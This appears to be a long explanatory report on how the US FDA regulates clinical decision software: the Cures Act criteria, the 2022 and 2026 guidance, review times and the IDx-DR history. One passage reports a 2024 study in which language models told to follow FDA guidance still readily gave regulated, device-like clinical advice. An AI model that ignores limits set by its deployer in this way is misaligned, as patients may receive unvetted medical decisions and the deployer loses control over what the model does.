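# Regulatory approval of clinical decision software: delay, evidence of benefit and risk, and systems that change after approval

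## What clinical decision software is and why regulators are said to be slow

Clinical decision software analyses information about a patient to inform, recommend or make a decision about their care. Clinicians and patients use it to diagnose and predict illness and to choose treatments. In the United States, companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, to sell much of this software. Critics have complained for at least a decade that the FDA is slow to grant permission.

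Clinical decision software covers a wide range of programs. Drug-interaction warnings are among the simplest. When a doctor enters a prescription, the program compares it with the patient's other medicines and shows an alert if the combination is known to be dangerous. The CITI Program, which trains researchers, lists these alerts among the usual examples of software that supports a clinician's judgement without directing it. The FDA generally does not treat such alerts as medical devices.

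Software that flags suspected strokes examines a CT scan of the head for signs of a blocked artery or of brain tissue that has lost its blood supply, and moves the scan up the queue so that a specialist sees it sooner. The specialist still makes the diagnosis. One such program comes from the Australian company Harrison.ai. According to the company's own figures, reported in AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage*, its sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom a test flags) was 89.2% on thin scan slices and 85.7% on thick ones. At those rates, the program misses about one stroke in nine on thin slices and one in seven on thick slices.

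UpDoc is a mobile app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients report their blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app tells them how to adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for changing the dose beforehand. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, handles only the conversation, according to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe. A fixed formula calculates the dose.

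### When software is a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can qualify on its own. Because the test is intended purpose, even very simple code can count. For example, a program that calculates a patient's insulin dose is a device, but one that uses equally simple arithmetic to total a hospital's insulin stock for the purchasing department is not.

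On 13 December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of medical software, including some decision support, from the legal definition of a device (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). Decision support is excluded only if it passes a four-part legal test. Drug-interaction alerts for clinicians usually pass. The stroke program and UpDoc went through FDA review as devices.

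Some software meets the definition of a device but escapes regulation because the FDA has announced that it will not enforce the requirements against it, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The agency's January 2026 guidance extends this policy to software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, provided the software meets the rest of the test. Previously, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, a program had to present a list of options to avoid regulation. Software under enforcement discretion is still legally a device. A company that relies on the policy avoids filing an application but takes the risk that the FDA will change the policy, which it can do without a new act of Congress.

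### Risk classes and routes to market

Federal law sorts devices into three classes by how much control the FDA needs for reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Class I devices, the least risky, carry only general controls, the basic duties that apply to every class unless a regulation grants an exemption. These include registering, following good manufacturing practice and reporting injuries. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* gives the manual toothbrush as an example of a device under general controls. For class II, the FDA adds special controls, such as performance standards, labelling rules, patient registries or particular test data, which it usually writes for one type of device. Class III is for devices that sustain life, prevent serious impairment or could cause unreasonable harm, when general and special controls cannot give the FDA enough assurance.

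A device type that was not on the market before the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 also starts in class III automatically, however harmless it is. Most software is much newer than that, so this default would be a heavy burden if there were no way to avoid it. Two of the three routes to authorisation (any FDA permission to market a device) let a device avoid class III.

The most common route is 510(k) clearance. The applicant must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device already lawfully on sale. The two must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technology, or the applicant must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The predicate can be a product from before 28 May 1976 or, as FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* explains, one that the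 agency has since found equivalent. Clearances can therefore form long chains, with each device cleared by comparison with the one before.

UpDoc came to market this way. Its predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing system, and the FDA found that the two had the same intended use, users and settings. The agency's published comparison lists only one difference in general characteristics, the range of insulins each product supports, and does not mention the conversational interface. The company supplied usability studies with patients and clinicians, software tests, a risk analysis and cybersecurity documents. In its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the FDA wrote "Not applicable" under the heading for clinical studies. There had been a trial of the underlying technology, and DHInsights, a digital health publication, describes a 2023 paper that reported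 better control of blood glucose than under standard care. However, the route did not require the FDA to base its decision on that trial.

De Novo classification is for new low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The applicant must show that general controls, with special controls if necessary, are enough to assure safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new classification, and later applicants can use the device as their predicate. For example, in 2018 the FDA granted De Novo status to software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blockage in one of the brain's large arteries. By June 2026, it had issued another 85 clearances under the same product code, to 27 groups of manufacturers (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*).

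Premarket approval is the most demanding route and the usual one for class III devices. The applicant cannot rely on a predicate device and must submit clinical data, often from trials, to support its claims for the device. The FDA uses that evidence to judge whether the device is safe and effective.

### Software that changes after release

All three routes developed around products that stay the same after manufacture. A locked algorithm, such as UpDoc's dosing formula, fits them reasonably well because it gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. A learning system is software whose model the maker retrains or revises on new data after release, continuously or in versions. Mesko (2026) points out in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that such a system may come to perform differently in use than it did in testing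 before sale. The difference may be for better or worse.

Many of the FDA's authorisations are for new versions of products it has already authorised. Alshahrani found that the agency's 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices cover only about 1,195 separate products. The company Aidoc had 35 authorisations for six product names, mostly because it sought clearance again each time it extended its triage software to flag another finding. A maker can now avoid some repeat applications by specifying later changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorises together with the device, as it did for UpDoc.

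### The 2016 claim

In September 2016 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project, published a report by a panel of 17 people on how AI might affect life by 2030. The part on health data, AI100's *Healthcare Analytics*, contains a short and much broader argument about regulation than its length suggests. It comes apart into four propositions:

- The FDA has been slow to approve innovative diagnostic software.
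- Part of the reason is "an unclear understanding of the cost/benefit tradeoffs of these systems".
- The US health privacy law, HIPAA, blocks flows of patient data to applications that could make use of them.
- If regulators accept effective reporting after release as a dependable hedge against some safety risks, faster initial approval may become possible.

The panel made all of these claims in one paragraph, without data or citations. They could still be right, but each needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

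The panel did not define "slow". It might mean that the FDA spends many months on each application, that Americans get a product later than patients elsewhere, or that few products reach the market at all. Only the first is directly about the agency's own speed. A shortage of products can have other causes, and the panel later named several when it asked why AI had not yet transformed the reading of medical images. It said that most hospital image archives had gone digital only in the previous decade, that fine judgements about a scan were hard for software, and that hospitals had little reason to buy because a radiologist would probably have to look at the images anyway.

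The claim about costs and benefits is causal, so supporting it requires evidence that uncertainty over benefit and harm lengthens review and that better knowledge would shorten it. It is at least as plausible that better knowledge would lead a regulator to refuse approval.

Privacy law is a separate obstacle from device law. The panel's example was a mobile app that checks drug interactions but cannot get the information it needs from patient records. Such an app could need no FDA review and still lack that information.

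The panel's proposal for faster approval was about "new treatments and interventions" in general, and its example of what better reporting could reveal was the side effects of drugs. Whether the proposal would work for software depends on whether postmarket monitoring, the collection and review of evidence on a device once it is in use, is "dependable". Manufacturers must already tell the FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and must report certain malfunctions. Under the proposal, monitoring would have to be good enough to replace some of the evidence the FDA now requires before sale.

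### The count of authorised devices and two opposite complaints

When the panel wrote, there was little AI for the FDA to approve. Alshahrani counted 42 authorisations of AI-enabled devices from 1995 to the end of 2015, about two a year, and 18 in 2016. In 2025 there were 335. The total to the end of June 2026 was 1,614, of which 1,230 (76.2%) were in radiology. The FDA cleared 1,553 of the total (96.2%) through 510(k), and the rest were 40 De Novo grants and 21 premarket approvals. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) found the same 510(k) share in an earlier copy of the same list, which had 1,430 authorisations to the end of 2025.

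These figures measure clinical decision software only approximately. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging systems, where the AI often sharpens the image or positions the patient and offers no diagnosis. The list also omits drug-interaction alerts that fall outside the device definition. The FDA compiles it mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that it is not comprehensive. The search method may explain why Mesko wrote in September 2026 that no authorised device used a large language model, although the FDA had cleared UpDoc the previous December. UpDoc's public summary refers to a "Conversation Service" but never mentions a language model, so a search for AI terms could easily miss it.

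Even with those gaps, the growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that the FDA holds everything up, but complaints of delay continue. In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let companies that already held a clearance for certain radiology AI release expanded versions without a new 510(k), in exchange for studies after release. In its announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the company blamed delays and costs for restricting American access compared with other nations. Harrison.ai had an obvious commercial interest in the petition, but its proposal is very close to the exchange that the 2016 panel had in mind.

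In April 2026, the FDA denied a request to exempt radiology AI devices from the 510(k) requirement. Its reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limitations of postmarket monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency also doubted that a past clearance shows a manufacturer is proficient in developing such devices. A final order in September kept the 510(k) requirement for four kinds of radiology software, according to 康 (2026), in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*.

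Other critics think the FDA is too lax. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue that approval has outpaced clinical validation. They counted only three devices with a linked trial of results that matter directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, published an argument that the FDA leaves health chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health unregulated, and that this does harm. Alshahrani is more cautious about the 510(k) figure, because 510(k) is the standard route for moderate-risk devices of every sort. Heavy use of it is not in itself a sign of weak oversight, though it does mean that most AI devices reach the market without independent evidence of clinical benefit.

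Both complaints can be true, because how long an application takes is separate from what evidence it must contain. The count of authorisations cannot settle either one, since it leaves out waiting times, refused or abandoned applications, and patient outcomes. The FDA received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. A company that revises its software every month may well find that long. But a review twice as long would have shown clinicians no more about whether patients do better on the app, unless the FDA had also asked for a clinical study.

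## Which software must be reviewed

A company whose software falls outside the legal definition of a device doesn't need FDA review, so that definition matters more to it than how fast the FDA works. The 21st Century Cures Act changed the definition about three months after the AI100 panel complained of delay. Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs* reported at the time that software lobbyists were "delighted" that the bill spelled out what the agency could not regulate.

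### The four criteria in the Cures Act

Decision support escapes the device definition only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria, which concern what the maker intends the software to do. In the text on govinfo, the US government's online publishing service, they amount to this:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system of sensors, such as the leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG).
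2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

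Congress left the FDA some power over software that would otherwise be exempt. The agency can still regulate a program that meets the criteria for class III, the highest risk class. It can also issue an order to regulate other decision support software if it finds that using the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Before issuing the order, it must publish its evidence and take public comments for at least 30 days. When a product combines several functions, the FDA can regulate only those that are devices, though it may consider how the other functions affect them.

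These provisions do not require a maker to tell the FDA that it considers its software excluded. Companies apply the test to their own products, so the process produces no register of software sold without review.

The wording also left a lot unclear. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA’s Regulation of Software* pointed out that the word "analyzes" is used both to disqualify programs that analyse images and to help qualify programs that analyse medical information. It was unclear how the FDA would tell software that supports a decision from software that directs one. The agency has answered these questions in guidance, which sets out its current thinking but is not binding.

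### The strict reading of 2022

The FDA published draft guidance in 2019 and the final version in September 2022. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the FDA interpreted the exclusion much more narrowly in the final version, and some kinds of software that had qualified under the draft no longer did.

The FDA narrowed the exemption mainly through the third criterion. Under its 2022 text, as transcribed by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, software failed the criterion if it gave one specific answer instead of a set of options, or if it supported a time-critical decision. A risk score for a particular disease counted as a specific answer. A program could therefore rank the treatments for an irregular heartbeat without review, but a program that estimated the same patient's risk of a heart attack was a device.

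The FDA based this reading on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the software did not prompt them. The agency reasoned that clinicians are more likely to rely too much on a single answer than on a list, and that in an emergency they have no time to consider anything else.

*FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* (McCarty, 2026) reports that the guidance met record pushback. Senator Bill Cassidy objected in April 2024 that it departed unacceptably from the Cures Act (Medmarc, *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*). The Act's text partly supports this objection, since the third criterion refers only to "recommendations" and does not mention lists, risk scores or urgency. The FDA's position on urgent decisions has more support in the fourth criterion, because a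 clinician with minutes to act can hardly review the basis for a recommendation.

### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance without first publishing a draft or asking for comments. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA accepts comments on any guidance at any time, but people could comment on this one only after the policy was in place.

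The biggest change is that the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation, but only where no other option is clinically appropriate. One example in the transcript *2026 FDA Guidance* (Innolitics, 2026) is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Gonzalez and Newberger found it puzzling that the FDA did not simply accept that such software meets the third criterion.

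The same policy now covers some risk scores. The FDA deleted the sentence that had classified every risk score as a specific output. Its new examples include a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program needs review if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours or uses genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established. The policy also covers a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The FDA does not say at what point between one day and 90 days a prediction stops needing review, and Gonzalez and Newberger raised the same difficulty about the cardiovascular example.

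The change makes little practical difference for time-critical software. The FDA removed nearly all mention of urgency from its discussion of the third criterion but kept it under the fourth. A program that fails any one criterion is a device, so software for urgent uses still needs review.

Two other changes help developers. Under the second criterion, the FDA in 2022 limited patient information to the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Its 2026 guidance also allows less usual information if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA now asks for a summary of the software's general approach, with detail suited to the user, and warns against information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger had considered the 2022 disclosure requirements virtually impossible to meet.

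The treatment of images and signals hardly changed. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it fails the first criterion. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and gives no cut-off. According to Innolitics' transcript, software may interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry, but it becomes a device if it analyses hourly oxygen readings. Software for patients or their carers also remains a device, even if it explains its reasoning.

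FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington did not consider it a fundamental shift toward deregulation, because so much of the earlier policy survived (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

Gonzalez and Newberger agreed that the FDA had at times been too conservative about low-risk software, but asked whether it was now putting innovation ahead of patient safety. They worried that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. That concern is hard to dismiss, because under enforcement discretion the FDA never sees the validation. It recommends that makers describe their studies to clinicians, who then have to judge the evidence themselves, usually with less time and statistical training than an FDA reviewer.

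### Three products put through the test

Review requirements apply very differently to a tool that matches patients to clinical guidelines, an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and a general chatbot.

| Criterion | Guideline-matching tool | Sepsis alert | General chatbot that a doctor asks for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Passes if it reads the diagnosis and history from the record | Passes with occasional test results and vital signs; fails with hourly or continuous readings | Passes with typed notes; fails if it analyses a scan or ECG trace |
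| 2. Medical information | Passes | Passes if it passes the first criterion | Doubtful, because its general training text is not verified medical information |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Passes | Fails: it gives a specific diagnostic output | Passes with a list of possibilities; fails with one definite diagnosis |
| 4. Basis open to review | Passes if it shows the guideline and how the patient matches it | Fails: the decision is time-critical | Probably fails |
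| Result | Not a device | Device | A device if its maker intends this use |

The guideline tool avoids being classed as a device only if its maker documents it well. The FDA illustrates this with two programs that rank drugs by the results of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does essentially the same job but does neither of these things, so it is a device.

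The sepsis alert fails the third and fourth criteria. Enforcement discretion does not apply to it, because that policy requires the software to meet all the other criteria. Building the alert into an electronic health record does not exempt it either. The Cures Act separately excludes such records, but under the text on govinfo, that exclusion does not cover functions that interpret a patient's record to diagnose disease.

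Hospitals were using sepsis alerts inside their record systems, without FDA review, before the 2022 guidance appeared. The best known is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the records company Epic. Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) noted that the news site STAT led its 2022 coverage with the FDA's view that such tools should be regulated as devices. Guidance is not binding, so it did not take any of these alerts out of use. To remove them, the FDA would have had to act against particular makers.

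The chatbot's intended use must be considered before any of the four criteria. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the literature on patient information, observes that general-purpose language models carry warnings against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly does so. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview.

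If a company sold the same chatbot to doctors as a diagnostic aid, it would have to meet the four criteria. A list of possible diagnoses could satisfy the third, and a single diagnosis might qualify for enforcement discretion if the alternatives were highly improbable. The fourth would be harder to meet, because the maker would need to describe how it had validated the model for this purpose, and the doctor would need to see which facts about the patient led to the answer. A chatbot can explain its answer on request, but the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached that answer.

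A maker can instead seek approval. Prof Valmed, which uses a version of ChatGPT to answer questions from a curated database of guidelines and published studies, received a European CE mark as a moderate-risk device in 2025. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes it as the first language model to gain such approval. Its restricted sources would probably make the second and fourth American criteria easier to meet than for a general chatbot.

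### Device-like advice from unauthorised models

A maker might try to keep a chatbot exempt from review by instructing it to give only advice that needs no authorisation. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested this approach in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. They prompted two popular language models to comply with the FDA's guidance and then gave them a range of clinical scenarios. Both readily produced the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates as a device.

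The experiment tested models from 2024, now well out of date, against the 2022 guidance. Some answers that counted as device-like then, such as a single recommendation in a non-urgent case, might qualify for enforcement discretion today. The result shows that an instruction is a weak way to enforce a legal boundary, but not that the companies broke the law. They had not marketed the models as medical devices, and the legal test depends more on the maker's intention than on any one answer.

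Doctors use general models in this way. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants described asking language models for diagnoses they might have missed. Several made their own list first, then checked it with the model. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Forming an opinion before seeing the software's answer should reduce automation bias, but interviews cannot show how often the model changed these doctors' minds or whether the changes were for the better.

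### Where the test breaks down

The fourth criterion assumes that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely primarily on the recommendation. A doctor can check a recommendation based on a guideline by reading the relevant passage and comparing it with the patient. When a model combines hundreds of variables, its maker can describe the training data and report the model's accuracy, but the doctor learns little from this about why the model gave a particular answer. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA considers it a device, partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

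Even complete disclosure may not help if doctors defer to the software anyway. The legal test is whether the maker intended to enable independent review, so a program can keep its exclusion even if no doctor reviews its recommendations. This weakness matters more now because in 2026 the FDA relaxed enforcement for software that gives a single answer and dropped its earlier statement that a single answer may increase automation bias. The guidance gives no evidence that the earlier concern was mistaken. The only source on automation bias in Innolitics' transcript of the 2026 text is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. Researchers could directly measure whether doctors defer more to one suggestion than to a ranked list, and the result would show whether the 2022 or the 2026 policy was better supported.

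A simple insulin calculator for patients fails the third criterion because its user is not a health professional, yet a patient can ask a general chatbot about insulin and get an answer that no regulator has checked. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the FDA should not presume that software is riskier because patients use it. It wrote that a tool that gathers information for a later appointment carries much less risk than one that tells a patient to change their medication immediately. But Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health.

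It is unclear how the FDA classifies the conversational part of UpDoc, the insulin app it cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to patients, but in September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. The statement would make sense if the FDA regards the fixed dosing formula as the device and the conversation as a separate function. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI leaves open which functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

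Any sharp line also gives companies a reason to design around it. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by automating administrative work or following up on established guidelines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that makers may design for category boundaries instead of actual risk. In the FDA's examples, a program that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings can qualify for enforcement discretion, but one that reads the scan itself needs review. Some redesigns to avoid review would serve the purpose of the Act, such as showing doctors the studies behind a recommendation, but others could make a product worse, such as removing a useful stream of heart-rate data only because it would trigger review.

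Relabelling a product can be an even easier way to avoid review. The FDA had earlier sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter in which it treated blood pressure measurement as inherently diagnostic. On the day it issued the decision support guidance, the agency also widened its policy on general wellness products, which are low-risk products for healthy living. Gonzalez and Newberger explain that a wearable may now estimate blood pressure without review if its maker avoids disease claims, validates any values that resemble clinical ones and meets several other conditions. The product may suggest that the user see a health professional but may not call the reading abnormal. They welcomed the change partly because the old rules had been uneven in practice. In their experience, when smaller and more cautious companies asked the FDA about features similar to those that large technology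 firms already sold, the agency would tell them that their products were devices.

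## How long review takes and what causes the delay

The FDA spent 85 days on UpDoc, but that was only the last part of bringing the product to market. "Review time" can mean FDA days, total days or development time. FDA days count only the time an application spends with the agency. Total days also include the time the company takes to answer the agency's questions. Development time runs from the first prototype to the first sale. It can last many years, and most of it passes before the company applies.

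The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts FDA days from when the agency receives an application complete enough to accept. The count stops while the application is on hold for more information and resumes when the company replies. Companies can ask for advice before they apply, for example on how to design a study. The FDA aims to send written feedback within 70 days, and met that goal for 99% of the requests it received in fiscal 2024. Neither FDA days nor total days include this stage.

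### User-fee goals and recent results

Device companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and in return the agency agrees to performance goals. The current agreement covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027, each of which starts in October of the previous calendar year. The table shows the goals for FDA days and the results for applications received in fiscal 2024, taken from the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026).

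| Route | Goal | Decided within goal | Average FDA days | Average applicant days | Average total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 95% within 90 FDA days | 98.8% | 75 | 69 | 144 |
| De Novo | 70% within 150 FDA days (80% from fiscal 2026) | 98.6% | 121 | 126 | 248 |
| Premarket approval, no advisory committee | 90% within 180 FDA days | 96.9% | 171 | 149 | 320 |

The FDA aims to decide a premarket approval application within 320 FDA days if the application goes to an advisory committee. By the end of June 2026, it had decided only two such applications from fiscal 2024.

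Fiscal 2024 is the latest year for which the FDA has made nearly all its decisions. Review times for later years look shorter than they really are because the FDA finishes the easy reviews first. By 30 June 2026 it had decided only about two in five of the 510(k)s it had accepted in fiscal 2026, and those took an average of 87 total days.

The agreement also sets goals for total days, which the FDA shares with industry because both sides affect the result. For 510(k)s, the goal fell from 128 days in fiscal 2023 to 124 in 2024 and 112 in 2025. The FDA missed the 2024 goal. The plain average for 2023 was 141 days, but the FDA counted that year's goal as met because the agreement prescribes its own method of calculation. The plain average for fiscal 2025 is also 141 days so far, so the FDA seems unlikely to meet the 112-day goal. De Novo requests have no total-time goal.

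Reviewers often finish very close to the goal date. Among 510(k)s received in fiscal 2024, about 40% of decisions came between day 85 and day 90. For premarket approvals without a committee, about 40% came between day 178 and day 180. The goals therefore seem to affect how quickly reviewers work. A shorter goal might lead to quicker decisions, but it might also lead to more requests for information, since a request stops the FDA's clock.

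The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would do little to speed up 510(k)s. MedTech Dive reported that their total-time goal would start again at 128 days and fall to 112 by the final year. De Novo applicants would get a firmer commitment. According to Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, the FDA would have to decide 90% of requests within 150 FDA days and meet each applicant within the first 30. The agency already decides more than 90% within 150 days, so the early meeting may make more difference than the new target.

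### Published review times for AI-enabled devices

The user-fee figures do not separate AI from other devices, but several studies have calculated review times from the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) covers all 952 entries from 1995 to November 2024. The median 510(k) took 134 days from submission to decision. The middle half took between 87 and 210 days, and the full range was 7 to 722. The median was 264 days for the 23 De Novo devices (middle half 149 to 364) and 349 days for the four premarket approvals.

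More recent devices have not been reviewed faster. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The median review time was 151 days for 510(k)s and 372 days for the nine De Novo devices. Across all 168 it was 162 days, with the middle half between 106 and 230. Innolitics counted 295 AI clearances in 2025, with a median review time of 142 days (*2025 Year in Review*). About a quarter took less than 90 days and 22% took more than 200.

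Good comparisons of review times for AI and other devices are scarce. The consultancy BCG, working with UCLA Biodesign, compared 691 AI devices that gained 510(k) clearance between 2010 and 2024 with 6,404 other devices that it considered comparable. The median review time was 133 days for the AI devices and 106 for the others. BCG's article does not explain how the team chose the comparison group, and that choice could account for much of the 27-day gap, because review times vary by device type. Orthopaedic 510(k)s received in fiscal 2024 averaged 111 total days, while those in the FDA's radiology office averaged 142. A comparison group with many orthopaedic devices would therefore tend to have shorter review times, even if software does not take longer to review.

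Comparing AI radiology devices with everything the radiology office reviews removes some of this problem. The AI radiology devices authorised in 2024 took a median of 146 days. The median for all 510(k)s the office received in fiscal 2024, with or without AI, was between 114 and 156 days. On these figures, AI devices take about as long as radiology devices in general. The comparison is rough because the AI devices are grouped by decision date and the office's 510(k)s by date of receipt, and because AI products make up a good part of the office's work. A convincing study would match AI and conventional products by type, year and kind of application, and none of these studies does.

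All the studies of AI devices also leave out failed applications. This matters little for radiology 510(k)s, since the FDA cleared 411 of the 455 it accepted in fiscal 2024, but it matters a lot for De Novo requests. Of the 72 De Novo requests of every kind that the FDA accepted that year, it granted 29 and declined 18, and the other 25 were withdrawn or deleted. If a request fails after nine months, the company has lost that time, but no published median for authorised devices includes it.

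### IDx-DR from first contact to first use

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, a leading cause of blindness. It was the first AI system the FDA authorised to give a diagnosis without a specialist reading the images.

Michael Abramoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, founded the company IDx. He and the FDA had been talking for eight years by the time the trial could go ahead in 2017, according to FDAnews' *Profile*. The *Profile* dates the company's founding to 2007, while Digital Diagnostics' *A Year in the Life of a Trailblazing AI Healthcare Company* dates it to 2010.

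Before a trial could start, someone had to decide what diagnosis to compare the software with, how accurate it had to be, and who should operate the camera. In the trial, trained operators at 10 primary care sites photographed the eyes of 900 people who had diabetes but no history of this eye disease. Certified photographers took separate, more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them.

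*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity (the share of people without the condition who test negative) of 90.7%. The targets, set in advance, were above 85% for sensitivity and above 82.5% for specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity started at 81.8%, so the true figure could be somewhat below the target.

In July 2017 HIT Consultant (2017) reported that IDx expected to finish the trial by the end of the summer. RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001* records that the FDA received the De Novo request on 12 January 2018 and granted it on 11 April. IDx (2018) had announced on 22 January that the software had breakthrough status, which entitles a device to expedited review. The University of Iowa's clinics started using the software in June, according to the American Medical Association.

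| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions with the FDA before the trial | About 2009 to 2017 | Eight years |
| Trial | 2017 | Less than a year |
| Analysis and application | Second half of 2017 to 12 January 2018 | A few months |
| FDA review | 12 January to 11 April 2018 | 89 days |
| Authorisation to first use | 11 April to June 2018 | About two months |

Formal review took 89 days, about 3% of the time between the first discussions and authorisation. That was much shorter than the average of 219 total days for De Novo requests received that fiscal year. The eight years before the trial cannot all be attributed to the FDA, because a start-up also needs time to develop its software and raise money. FDAnews does not report how much of that time was due to each side. Still, agreeing on what to prove and preparing for the trial clearly took far longer than the trial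 itself.

Later versions of IDx-DR took longer to review than the original, even though the company now had a predicate of its own. One 510(k) review took 181 days, from 11 December 2020 to 10 June 2021 (510k Database's *K203629 IDx-DR*). The application for version 2.3 was dated 21 September 2021, and the FDA cleared it nearly nine months later, on 17 June 2022 (FDA's clearance letter, *IDx-DR v2.3*). The company reused data from the 2017 trial for that version, according to Innolitics.

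### Possible causes of delay

Devices without a predicate take much longer to review. AI devices on the De Novo route took about twice as long as those on the 510(k) route in the longer study, and about two and a half times as long in 2024. *Beyond the 510(k)* found a similar gap for devices in general, with a mean of 338 days for De Novo requests and 150 for 510(k)s. But few AI products take the De Novo route. Almost all of those cleared through 510(k) in 2024 named a predicate, typically one that had reached the market only about two years earlier. IDx-DR's quick review suggests that a missing predicate need not cause delay if the company and the FDA have already agreed on the evidence. But IDx-DR also had expedited status, so it is unclear which of the two made the difference.

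Unsettled evidence standards do most of their harm before a company submits an application, so the harm is hard to measure. IDx-DR's history is only one case, and nobody publishes similar histories for hundreds of products. Zapotoczny and colleagues found indirect evidence in devices labelled for children, where the evidence needed is often less clear. These devices had a median review time of 162 days, compared with 134 for other devices, and were more likely to list a registered clinical trial (14% compared with 2%). They suggest that reviewers may expect more data for children. This evidence is weak because there were only 42 such devices and the difference in review time was barely significant.

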